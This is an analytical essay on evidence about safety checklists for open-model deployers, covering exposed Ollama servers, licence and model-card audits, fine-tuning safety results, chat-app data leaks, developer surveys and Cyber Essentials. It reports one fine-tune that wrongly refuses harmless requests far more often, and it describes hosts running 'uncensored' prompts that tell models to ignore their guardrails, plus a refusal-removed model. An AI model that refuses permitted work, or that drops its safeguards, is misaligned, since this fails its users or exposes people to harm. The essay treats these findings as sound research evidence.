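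Basing the list on incidents makes its content more credible but gives almost no evidence of how people use it. The list's download page, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), credits hundreds of AI security experts with developing it. Their votes show what specialists worry about, and small deployers without a specialist may have different problems. Vulnerability databases mostly cover flaws in widely installed software, so if the founders' assistant gives one customer another customer's address, the incident will probably never appear in them.

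Even a complete record of incidents would not show whether the OWASP list works. If reports of excessive agency fell by half next year, the cause could be developers following OWASP's advice or agent software starting to require approval by default. A database of failures also cannot show how many teams used the list and avoided a failure.

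## What scans and repositories show about deployers of open models

Researchers can study some of what deployers of open models do without surveying them. A self-hoster's server may accept requests from anyone on the internet, an application's code may be public on GitHub, and a fine-tuner may publish a model card with a new version. This evidence comes from AI deployers rather than surgeons or web developers, but it doesn't show whether the deployers had seen a checklist, so it can't show what a checklist changed.

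### Servers that answer strangers

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a 2026 report by the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, describes a 293-day search that found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries answering requests from the internet.

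Anyone who reaches such a server may be able to use its model for free. A spammer, for example, could generate thousands of emails while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS describes the servers that stay online as "often lacking authentication" but gives no percentage, so some of the 175,108 may require a key. Still, many self-hosters seem to have missed a precaution that takes about a minute to check.

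The total greatly overstates the number of steady deployments, because most hosts appeared only occasionally. (The host counts below, and the middle row, are calculated from the published figures.)

| Times the scan saw the host | Hosts | Share of hosts | Share of all sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | About 63,000 | 36% | Under 1% |
| 2 to 100 | About 89,000 | 51% | About 23% |
| More than 100 | About 23,000 | 13% | 76% |

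Some hosts in the first row may belong to people who tried a model for an evening, and others may be duplicates. Home internet providers often change a customer's IP address, so one computer could appear as several if the researchers identified hosts by address, as internet scans usually do. The 23,000 in the last row is a better estimate of the number of lasting deployments.

The scan also doesn't show whether a firm or a hobbyist runs a host. By one classification, 56 per cent of hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. By a broader one, 32 per cent were on telecom and home networks and another 32 per cent were with the largest cloud companies. The type of network doesn't identify the operator, since a small firm may run its server on ordinary office broadband and a student may rent a cloud machine. The researchers could not classify 16 to 19 per cent of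 hosts.

Some of these hosts are probably similar to the server of the two founders who run the customer-support model. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and hosts at small cloud companies tended to stay online and keep their models running, as a business's server would. But nobody knows how many of the hosts have customers.

More than 48 per cent of hosts advertised tool calling, which means the model can request actions from other software, such as running code or opening a file. SentinelLABS considers tool calling on a poorly protected, publicly reachable host the most severe risk it found. The percentage probably overstates this risk, because Ollama lists tool calling as a feature of the installed model, even if the host's owner has connected no application to carry out the model's requests. Researchers would have to examine the applications connected to these models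 to find out how many of the models have more power than they need.

A few owners had removed safeguards on purpose. At least 201 hosts, about one in 870, used a ready-made "uncensored" prompt with instructions for the model to ignore its guardrails. The scan captured only some of the prompts.

The other owners may never have heard of a checklist, or may have read one and ignored it. Some may have copied the setting from a tutorial without knowing what it did. The scan also doesn't count closed servers, so it can't measure the share of Ollama users who make this mistake. Anyone who installs Ollama and leaves the setting alone avoids the mistake without reading anything, which is a good argument for safe defaults.

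Repeated scans could still help test a checklist. Researchers could send the checklist to the owners of a randomly chosen half of the open hosts, then count how many hosts in each half were still open a month later. They would need network providers to forward it, because an IP address rarely identifies its owner.

### Whether a maker's terms reach the application

Licences give some evidence of whether instructions from a model's maker reach the people who use the model, which scans of servers don't show. Many licences restrict what people may do with a model. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined licences on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. About 12 per cent of licensed models had such restrictions. Typical clauses forbid using the model to deceive people, break the law or create malware.

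A use restriction is a fair test of whether upstream instructions reach downstream developers. Unlike a voluntary checklist, it comes with the model and may be legally binding, and a developer can pass it on by copying a file. If developers fail to pass on even these restrictions, they probably won't pass on a separate document of advice any more reliably.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, matched popular models with the GitHub projects whose code loads them. They compared the licences for 362,424 such links and found a conflict in 35.5 per cent, nearly always because the project had dropped the model's restrictions. In 85 per cent of the conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning and the project had a permissive one, which lets people use the code for almost anything. The researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for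 86 per cent of the conflicts.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, the same researchers (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licences from training data to model to application. They report that licences written for machine learning were kept in only 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application. For example, of the 321 applications with a recognisable licence that used StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 had dropped its terms.

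The label also rarely survived in the 2025 study, which found an even lower rate of 0.4 per cent. The two samples differ, and the later one covers only the roughly 7 per cent of Hugging Face models that declare their training data. The 2025 study also counts an application once for every dataset its model declares, which gives some models much more weight than others.

These figures are a much weaker test of whether developers obey the terms. A project's licence mainly covers the developer's own code, so a developer can release that code under a permissive licence and still follow the model's terms, or include those terms in a separate file. Many applications also download the model from Hugging Face when they run, so the GitHub project never contains it. Whether the developer must then repeat the model's terms is a legal question.

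The share of links that conflict depends heavily on how a conflict is defined. The European Commission's compatibility table flags only 3.2 per cent of the links, while the researchers' rules flag 35.5 per cent. Jewitt and colleagues explain that the Commission's table was not designed for machine-learning licences. That is a good reason to prefer their rules, but the elevenfold difference is still a reason for caution about the exact figure.

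The pattern also looks more like inattention than a decision to remove restrictions. In the 2025 study, about 91 per cent of all project licences were permissive, compared with 92 per cent for projects using a permissively licensed model. Developers apparently gave their code their usual licence, whatever the model's licence required. Because of this habit, permissive terms would usually appear to be kept even if nobody had read them.

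A third audit supports this explanation. Permissive licences have conditions too, such as keeping the original copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that only 5.75 per cent of applications kept the notice of a model that had supplied complete paperwork. Yet 74.2 per cent of the permissively licensed applications they checked had complete licence files of their own, so these developers evidently know how to handle one. GitHub offers to add a licence file when someone creates a project, but nothing similar reminds developers to add the model's notice.

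Model makers often give deployers little to pass on. In the same audit, about 96 per cent of permissively labelled models came without the full text of their licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, only 106 had model cards that mentioned an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither their cards nor their licences refer to it, so a deployer could read everything that came with a model without learning that the policy exists.

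Licence terms also change as people build new models from old ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found that they tended to become less restrictive. The original maker's restrictions may already be gone by the time a small team picks a fine-tuned version.

These studies did not record whether developers had read the licence, let alone a safety checklist. Whether a project's licence includes a clause against malware also doesn't show whether the project is used for malware. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking". Public GitHub projects also include many experiments and student exercises, and companies like the two founders' usually keep their code private.

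### Model cards as checklists

A model card is more like a checklist than a licence is. Hugging Face's template has headings for topics such as risks and limitations, and the uploader decides what to write under them. Anyone who starts from the template has therefore had the chance to see a safety prompt, but none of the studies below separates these people from those who don't use it.

About 67 per cent of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had a model card. Fine-tuned models tended to have shorter cards than their parent models, and more of their cards used templates or automatically generated text. For safety, the trend should be the opposite, because a fine-tuned model needs new test results.

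Estimates of how many model cards cover safety differ widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that about 65 of 100 Hugging Face cards mentioned safety evaluation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found a safety risk field for only 9.76 per cent of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Both results can be right because they measure different things.

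Mamirov and colleagues counted a topic as present even if the card mentioned it only superficially. They found that cards often mentioned safety evaluation but rarely described it in depth. Chae and colleagues cite a typical disclaimer, which warns that the model "may generate harmful content". A deployer cannot learn from this warning which harmful requests the model answers or how often.

Erfan and colleagues used an OWASP program that collects information about a model into a machine-readable list. The program found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is very hard to believe. Mamirov and colleagues found information about usage under 97 different headings, so a program that expects particular wording will overlook much of it. The true share of cards that mention safety is therefore probably well above 9.76 per cent.

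The samples also differ in who wrote the cards. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific content in 75.2 per cent of the cards for the 500 most-downloaded models. Within that group, download counts did not predict how much a card said about safety, but the publisher made a big difference. Cards from Meta and Google used many safety-related terms, while Qwen's used few. A small sample of prominent models will include many cards written by large companies, and a sample of 98,000 probably has a much larger share written by individuals.

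For *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) took a census of public models fine-tuned from four small base models and two larger ones. They used keywords to discard model cards that seemed uninformative, then had a language model read the rest and answer four yes-or-no questions about each.

| What the card documents | Four small base models (2,688 fine-tunes) | Llama 3.1 8B (3,353 fine-tunes) | Qwen3.5 27B (132 fine-tunes) |
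|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 1,067 (40%) | 1,878 (56%) | 101 (77%) |
| Training method | 1,060 (39%) | 2,085 (62%) | 105 (80%) |
| Training data | 362 (13%) | 815 (24%) | 57 (43%) |
| Safety aims or measures | 147 (5%) | 324 (10%) | 12 (9%) |

In all three groups, safety was the least documented item by far. Fine-tuners already know the task and the method when they write the card, and training software can fill in some of the details, but they usually have to test the model before they can report on its safety. The *PLOS ONE* animal researchers similarly added facts about food and lighting but hardly improved the rest of their papers.

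These counts may miss safety notes in the discarded cards, but they also include notes that describe no safety measure. Han and Takahashi record "refusal removal" as a safety note in their list of models chosen for testing. Deployers benefit from knowing that a model's refusals have been removed, but this is hardly evidence of safe practice. Probably fewer fine-tuners documented a real safety test than the last row suggests.

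A missing note doesn't prove that the fine-tuner ran no tests, since some people test a model and publish nothing. Researchers can ask about this in interviews and surveys, though deployers may describe their habits too favourably.

### How safety changed after fine-tuning

Han and Takahashi also chose 11 of the models to test, each a fine-tune of a small model (Llama 3.2 1B or Qwen3 1.7B). They compared each fine-tune with the official version of the same model trained to follow instructions. The safety score, averaged over five sets of prompts, is 100 if a model complies with none of the harmful requests and 0 if it complies with all of them. The table shows the change from the official version, so a negative number means the fine-tune was less safe.

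| Fine-tune and purpose | Safety note on the card? | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|
| **Built on Llama 3.2 1B** | | |
| Aegis: conversation, trained on safety data | Yes | −14.2 |
| v2-FC: calling functions | No | −5.7 |
| code-instruct: writing code | No | −3.1 |
| CyberXP: assessing cyber threats | Yes | −2.0 |
| Abliterated: refusals removed | Yes | −1.9 |
| APIGen: calling functions | Yes | −1.1 |
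| Vikhr: following instructions | No | +6.2 |
| **Built on Qwen3 1.7B** | | |
| Sushi-Coder: writing code | No | −13.5 |
| hh_harmful: trained on harmful data | No | −2.7 |
| DynaGuard: screening content | Yes | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-FC: using tools | Yes | +18.5 |

Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group and none for the Qwen group. But the Llama average includes Meta's original base model, which never had the instruction training that produced the official version. The base model scored 17.5 points lower than the official version, but not because someone had damaged a safer model by fine-tuning it. Without the base model, the average loss is 3.1 points. Aegis scored much like the base model, including on the study's other measures, so its maker may have started from that model. Without Aegis and the base model, the average loss is little more than 1 point.

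Fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose can therefore do serious damage, as it apparently did to Sushi-Coder, but it doesn't always. The results vary so much that two founders could not predict what would happen to their own model without running the test prompts.

They should include harmless requests among those prompts, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score. Qwen3-FC gained 18.5 points for safety, but it also wrongly refused harmless requests about 30 percentage points more often than the official version. Much of its improvement may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

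The safety notes on the cards did not predict these results. On average, the six models with a note scored about the same as the official versions, while the five without one lost 3.7 points. But without Qwen3-FC, the other five models with a note also lost an average of 3.7 points. Eleven models are too few to show that notes never help, but a deployer shouldn't accept a note in place of a test.

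The experiment may understate how much safety some models lost. Han and Takahashi gave every model a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which many deployers may not do. Even the model with its refusals removed lost only 1.9 points, so either the removal worked poorly or the test missed much of its effect. The researchers also picked the models by hand to cover a wide range of purposes, including harmful ones, so the averages don't describe fine-tunes in general. No one knows whether the fine-tuners followed a checklist, so the scores can't show whether following one protects a model.

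### Wrapper apps that exposed their users

An API wrapper doesn't run a model server that could be left open, but it often stores its users' conversations. Early in 2026, an independent researcher found that one popular wrapper, Chat & Ask AI, had exposed hundreds of millions of private messages, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. The messages included users' questions about how to kill themselves painlessly and how to make methamphetamine. The app passes messages to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but those models did not cause the leak.

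Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* gives the researcher's estimate of 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. 404 Media also saw emails supporting the researcher's account, so the exposure is well supported. The total is less certain because the many outlets that repeated it all relied on the same researcher, who analysed a smaller sample of the data, according to Fox News.

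The app stored its data in Firebase, a Google service that saves developers from running their own database. Developers write rules that decide which users may read which records. If the rules let any signed-in user read everything, a stranger can do so just by signing in. Outsiders could easily get this kind of access to Chat & Ask AI's database, and 404 Media attributes this partly to Firebase's defaults. Ollama's default, by contrast, protects people who leave it unchanged.

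Malwarebytes describes the mistake as well known and documented, so Codeway, the company that owns the app, could have found a warning about it. It is unknown whether its developers had read one or had ever used a security checklist. Codeway made this basic error despite its size and experience. It dates from 2020, and the app has more than 50 million downloads, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*.

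A second leak may reflect the same company's habits. Cloud Security Alliance's *When Apps Expose User Data* describes an app for making AI videos that exposed more than 8 million media files, including nearly 2 million private images and videos, through a badly configured storage folder. It links the app to the developer of another app that had exposed hundreds of millions of messages. The two leaks are therefore weaker evidence of a widespread problem than two unrelated leaks would be.

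Other companies have made similar mistakes. In an earlier case, 404 Media reported that researchers had got into the systems of Chattr, which sells AI hiring software to fast-food chains, and could apparently accept or reject job applicants. In October 2026, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported a leak at 302.ai, which gives customers access to many companies' models. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), though nobody had confirmed any misuse.

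These cases can't show how common such leaks are, because journalists report only the exposed databases. One of the researchers in the Chattr case had written a program to search companies with .ai web addresses for exposed Firebase credentials. A similar search that also counted the companies without a problem would give a failure rate, and repeating it after someone sent out a checklist could show whether the rate had changed.

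A model's host can cut off a wrapper that breaks its terms, but it doesn't normally see how the wrapper stores its users' messages. The ten-item list in the first section would not have helped either, because it requires a key for the model's endpoint and the removal of personal details from the training data, but has no item about the database of past conversations. The two founders could tick all ten items and still expose every customer's messages. They need an eleventh item: "We signed up as a new customer, asked the database directly for another customer's messages, and got nothing."

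## What deployers say in interviews and surveys

Deployers can explain why they skip a precaution, which scans and repositories can't show. But those who agree to talk may be unusually careful.

### Who answered

The closest study of this kind is *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people who build software on models that others trained which failures worried them, what they did about those failures, and what got in the way.

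The researchers sought interviews with 667 people on Hugging Face who were either paying subscribers or members of larger organisations there. Seventeen agreed and 13 turned up. The researchers added five developers from their own network, then discarded two interviews that produced nothing useful, which left 16. Seven of the 16 worked for large organisations, and only six worked for small ones or on open-source projects. The people who gave up an hour for 20 dollars to talk about AI safety were probably more interested in it than the 98 per cent of those contacted who did not.

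The survey recruited 130 information technology workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers removed 27 who lacked relevant experience, 15 whose accounts of a recent AI project were unconvincing, and two who failed attention checks. Some of the remaining 86 may also have exaggerated, but convincingly enough to pass the screening.

### Worry and work

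Of the 86 respondents, 97 per cent rated the content of fine-tuning data as very or extremely important, and 87 per cent said the same of leaks of private data from the model. The average scores for all eight concerns fell between 4.21 and 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 5. Such uniform scores are not very informative, because it is easy to call a risk important and respondents did not have to choose between risks.

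The respondents then rated how often they did certain things, from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task").

| Practice | Interviewees who mentioned it (of 16) | Average survey score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensuring the quality of the data | 9 | 3.25 |
| Security practices, such as encrypting data and models | 9 | 3.24 |
| Working with other teams and experts | 9 | 3.09 |
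| Testing for failures | 14 | 3.07 |
| Refining the model or system repeatedly | 11 | 3.04 |
| Building a set of test cases | 10 | 3.01 |
| Keeping clear documentation | 10 | 2.93 |
| Collecting users' feedback on failures | 9 | 2.86 |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of the model | 7 | Not in the survey |
| Monitoring inputs and outputs after launch | 7 | Not in the survey |
| Studying the model before choosing it | 5 | Not in the survey |

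Gao and colleagues conclude that developers are well aware of the risks but often do too little about them. The scores only partly support this. Respondents worried most about data and also reported doing the most about it, with more than 80 per cent treating data quality as a regular or critical task. Documentation and user feedback were weaker. Between 24 and 34 per cent gave documentation low priority, depending on the type of failure, and 13 per cent never collected user feedback.

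Gao and colleagues suggest that developers may see feedback as someone else's job. But several open-source developers who ran whole projects also said they released their software "as is" and rarely went back to users' comments. The two founders with the customer-support model could easily do the same, leaving nobody to read the complaints.

The researchers also believe that developers neglect the earliest stage, choosing a model. Only five interviewees mentioned studying a model's documentation or test results first. This is plausible, but people don't mention everything they do. The survey left out most practices that fewer than half of the interviewees had brought up, so it has no figures for this one, or for filters or monitoring. It also didn't ask about following a checklist, so it can't show how many deployers use one.

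### How the answers could flatter

Interviewees used "testing for failures" to describe very different amounts of work. One picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. Another used a language model to grade outputs for bias and invented facts. A third scored outputs automatically and passed the worst to human reviewers. All three could truthfully say in a survey that they tested regularly, though the first would probably miss most of the damage that fine-tuning can do to a model's refusals.

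The order of the questions may have made the answers more flattering. Gao and colleagues asked interviewees about their concerns before asking about their practices, hoping to keep the answers close to real experience. But someone who has just called privacy a serious concern may be reluctant to admit having done nothing about it.

The survey's documentation scores look high compared with what fine-tuners publish. At least two-thirds of the respondents apparently treated documentation as a regular or critical task, whereas only 5 to 10 per cent of the model cards in Han and Takahashi's census had a safety note. The two figures come from different groups, and a company may keep good records that it never publishes. Still, the gap is large enough that the survey is better read as an upper limit on what deployers do.

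### No specialist, and a good brand

Respondents rated their agreement with 11 statements about difficulties, again from 1 to 5. Lack of staff and poor documentation of models and datasets tied for first at 4.26, followed by gaps in technical knowledge at 4.21. Unclear policy scored 4.01, and 79 per cent agreed that it was a problem. But ten of the 11 difficulties scored between 4.00 and 4.26, too close together to rank with only 86 respondents. Every statement described a problem, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would have raised all the scores.

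In an interview, one developer said their company banned "untrusted" third-party software libraries without defining the word, so staff had to decide for themselves. OWASP's advice to use models only from "verifiable sources" could leave a small team in the same position. Another interviewee knew of no measure that would show whether a model was safe enough. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, similarly found that the problems with models and data that developers discussed online often had no concrete solution.

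A good checklist could replace a vague rule with a specific one, but someone still has to carry it out, and a long list adds work for teams that are already short of staff.

Half of the interviewees dealt with the shortage partly by trusting the companies that made their models, datasets or services. One open-source developer said that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." But Meta tells developers that its Llama models are not meant to be deployed without further safeguards.

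Some of this trust is reasonable. Two founders cannot inspect the data that a large company used to train a model, and choosing a reputable source is a common checklist item. But they cannot tell from the maker's reputation how the model will behave after they fine-tune it, or whether their assistant will invent a refund policy.

### What goes wrong in public

Gao and colleagues classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, to see whether developers worry about the right things. A case could fall into several categories.

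| Problem | Average concern (1 to 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 4.27 | 50% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 31% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 28% |
| Problems in fine-tuning data | 4.56 | 8% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 4.55 | 2% |

Developers seem most worried about the problems that cause the fewest incidents. However, the incident database relies largely on news coverage, and a journalist can report a chatbot's insult without learning that it came from the training data. Many of the incidents also involve other kinds of product, such as self-driving cars. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that developers have the wrong priorities. It is better evidence for including misuse by ordinary users on the list, since even developers who test their models carefully may not consider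 what customers will use them for. In some incidents, for example, employers let software dismiss staff without human review.

Gao and colleagues recommend a regularly updated checklist of specific actions, especially for small companies and open-source projects. They write that no concrete checklist yet exists for practical AI failures, though the University of Oxford's list now comes fairly close. To support their recommendation, they cite a code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues, but the checklists in that experiment had no detectable effect beyond that of a plain instruction. The interviews show that developers want clearer guidance, but not whether a checklist would change what they do.

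### Useful or hollow

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies on a checklist for finding and reducing unfair treatment of different groups by AI systems. In 14 interviews, they showed people a surgical checklist and asked what an AI equivalent should and should not do. They then held 27 workshops in which participants marked items as easy or difficult and suggested changes.

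Most participants liked the idea of a checklist. At their companies, fairness work depended on individuals who happened to notice a problem and were willing to be what one participant called the "annoying squeaky wheel". A required checklist would give such people a routine occasion to raise problems, much as the Michigan programme gave nurses the authority to stop a doctor. Participants also wanted worked examples, managers' support, and checklist items timed for when the team was already pausing.

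Some of them also feared that teams would tick the items superficially and believe that they had dealt with fairness. One recalled people who had completed a security compliance list and thought they were safe: "And they were not good." Another warned that teams could easily game any item with a numerical target.

This last warning applies to giving founders test prompts with a pass mark. If the founders add the failed prompts to their training data and rerun the test, the model may pass without having become much safer. Keeping some prompts out of training would help. Madaio and colleagues preferred vague wording like "scrutinise the system for potential harms" because it starts a discussion, but such an item would give two founders without safety experience very little to discuss.

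The participants expected particular trouble asking affected people for their views and monitoring fairness after launch. Some teams already checked for unfairness before launch but had no process for doing so afterwards. These findings fit the low score for user feedback in the survey by Gao and colleagues, and the two groups were different enough that their agreement gives both results some support.

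Participants from start-ups said that a checklist would be useful for suggesting questions, but that they had no formal process for any part of software development. The advice to fit a checklist into existing routines is little use to such a team. It would first have to decide when to use the checklist, for example by agreeing that nobody releases a new model until both founders have seen the test results.

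Madaio and colleagues recount earlier research on aviation, where aircraft makers often wrote the checklists that airlines used, and the airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots then skipped or merged items that seemed to repeat other checks, and sometimes missed essential actions. Deployers who receive a model maker's general guide may do the same.

Some companies now adapt general checklists to their own circumstances. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examined how practitioners do this with a fairness checklist. Data scientists and product managers changed its items and built them into their existing tools, according to the summary in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). Adapting a list takes work, and a team of two has no product manager and little time, so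 a list written for its exact situation would probably suit it better.

### Better habits, or different people

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of how companies practise responsible AI, which covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. In studies from before 2022, many practitioners had never heard of the tools that researchers showed them. From 2023 onwards, more practitioners were already using such tools, and several studies describe regular procedures, whereas earlier studies had found practitioners improvising.

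Some of this change is probably real. In one of the better comparisons, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But most of the trend comes from comparing different people. Companies have created specialist jobs in responsible AI, and researchers who interview the people in those jobs will hear about more established procedures. Small deployers have no such jobs. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups had more difficulty than large companies making room for this work because they were under pressure to survive.

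More practitioners have used these tools, but not always correctly. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that practitioners lacked the knowledge or training they needed. In one study, participants tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

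### Easy to use is not the same as effective

In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined how people test these tools by reading 37 publications about 27 of them, including software, documentation templates and workshop guides. Most of the evaluations concerned usability, or how easily people could use the tool as its designers intended. This differs from effectiveness, which is whether using the tool causes the intended change. A team might find a model card template easy to fill in and still release the same model it would have released otherwise.

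Only four of the 37 publications reviewed by Berman and colleagues directly discussed effectiveness. One described a workshop guide tried out in a classroom, another covered a series of pilot workshops, and the other two made general points. Berman and colleagues selected the tools for variety, so these numbers don't describe all responsible-AI tools.

They also question the usual aim of fitting a tool into people's existing work, which the participants in the fairness study had asked for. If the ordinary way of building AI leaves out people whom the system may harm, a tool that doesn't disrupt it may not change that. Both positions are reasonable, since teams may never use a checklist that takes an afternoon, but one that takes a minute may only confirm what they were already doing. Usability tests can't show how much disruption is worthwhile, because they don't measure what the team does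 afterwards.

They also criticize many evaluations for putting one person alone in front of a tool, although large companies build AI in teams. This matters less for small deployers, because working alone is fairly realistic for a solo developer. The exercises are less realistic in that participants do them for a researcher, with no customers waiting for a release.

### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have given deployers of open models a safety checklist and measured what they did next. The two reviews make it less likely that such a trial has been overlooked. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues found, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. But neither review rules it out, because Berman and colleagues finished their search in 2022 and Deng and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025, so both would miss later trials. The later review also excluded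 studies with no participants from industry, so it would have missed a trial that involved only hobbyists.

Madaio and colleagues planned to try their fairness checklist with working teams, mainly to get more feedback. A favourable response would have shown that people liked the checklist, but not that it changed their work.

Recruiting enough deployers for a trial would be hard. Gao and colleagues got 13 interviews from 667 invitations. At that rate, a trial with two groups of 150 deployers would need more than 15,000 invitations, though more people might agree to receive a checklist than to talk for an hour. A website that distributes models could avoid most of this problem by showing the checklist to a random half of the people who download a model, then comparing what the two groups publish.

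## When a certificate, a law or a supplier stands behind the list

A deployer that ignores a safety checklist usually loses nothing, at least at first. In a few cases, though, ignoring one has consequences. A firm without a required certificate can't bid for a contract, a manufacturer without a published policy breaks the law, and a company that violates its supplier's rules loses access to the model its product runs on. None of these cases was a randomised trial, but some can be roughly compared with firms, countries or years where the same advice was voluntary.

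### A certificate for five basic controls

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations of any size against common attacks from the internet. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), the official evaluation, sets out its five controls:

- Firewalls: outsiders can reach only the services that need to be reachable.
- Secure configuration: computers and network devices run only what they need for their job.
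- User access control: only authorised people have accounts, and each account opens only what its owner needs.
- Malware protection: known malicious software can't run.
- Security updates: software has the available fixes for known flaws.

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation completes an online assessment, has it signed off at board level and sends supporting documents for review. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems. Both certificates last a year.

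The government requires the certificate for central government contracts that involve personal information or certain computer services. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders, and 35 per cent named government contracts as their main reason for first certifying, the most common answer. The number of certificates issued each month rose from 500 in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024.

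Even so, the scheme has hardly reached the smallest firms.

| Size of firm | Share of UK private firms certified |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 staff | 0.2% |
| 10 to 49 staff | 3.8% |
| 50 to 249 staff | 12.6% |
| 250 staff or more | 30.8% |

The first row overstates the problem somewhat, because it includes many people who work alone and have few computers to protect. But it also includes two-person AI companies, which will rarely bid for a government contract.

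It is harder to tell what organisations do without a certificate. In a comparison survey, 13 per cent of organisations that had never been certified had used the scheme's published guidance. In a separate government survey in 2023, 20 per cent of businesses reported following all five controls, far more than the share that hold a certificate. Some of those firms may be as secure as certified ones, but nobody checked their answers.

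Most certificate holders said the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks (85 per cent) and their confidence that they were protected (91 per cent). But they also believed they would have applied the controls if they had never certified. Asked to rate from 1 to 10 how fully they would have applied each one, they gave averages between 8.4 and 9.2. Pye Tait Consulting suspects they were overconfident, which is plausible. One large company learned through the scheme that it had 500 to 600 machines that nobody had been monitoring, all near the end of their supported life. People who have since fixed a problem like that may easily believe they would have found it anyway.

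### Ninety-two per cent fewer claims

Insurance claims are more persuasive than opinions because they record actual damage. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency, compared organisations with the same insurance policy and found 80 per cent fewer claims in 2022 among those with the certificate. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* and a UK minister's speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, give a later figure of 92 per cent. The minister said the government had always believed the scheme improved security and "we can now prove that it does".

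The claims data can't prove this, because firms choose whether to certify. Firms that seek certification probably already install updates and close old accounts. If the certificate holders were right that they would have applied the controls anyway, the certificate caused little of the difference.

However, selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. With 92 per cent fewer claims, certified organisations make one claim for every 12 or 13 made by the same number of uncertified ones. Carefulness alone probably doesn't reduce claims that much, though other differences between firms could add to its effect. For instance, some certified organisations receive insurance with the certificate at no extra cost, and they may be less likely to claim than firms that bought a policy because they felt at risk. The percentage could also be unstable if it is based on a small number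 of claims.

A real benefit is therefore likely, but its size is unknown. There is better evidence for the controls themselves. Pye Tait Consulting cites a study of 20 small and medium-sized firms in which the five controls, when applied, fully dealt with 69 per cent of 137 vulnerabilities and partly dealt with another 29 per cent. The study doesn't show whether a certificate makes firms apply the controls.

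According to the NCSC, one of the UK's largest wealth management companies asked more than 2,800 independent partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents fell by about 80 per cent. This case avoids part of the selection problem because the larger company chose the certificate, so the result doesn't come only from unusually careful volunteers. It is still a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and other security improvements may have contributed to the fall. Of these examples, it is the closest to a small deployer's situation, because the partners were independent businesses, a company they depended on made the request, and someone tested their compliance.

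### From a voluntary code to a law

In 2018, the UK published a voluntary code of practice with 13 guidelines for makers of connected consumer devices, such as cameras and door locks. Three of the guidelines became law in April 2024. Makers may no longer ship devices with a shared default password, and they must publish a way to report security flaws and state how long a product will receive security updates.

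An outsider can check the second requirement by looking at the maker's website. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells people who find a flaw whom to contact and what will happen next. The consultancy Copper Horse has looked for such policies every year since 2018, and the latest results are in Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*. (IoT, the internet of things, means everyday devices with an internet connection.)

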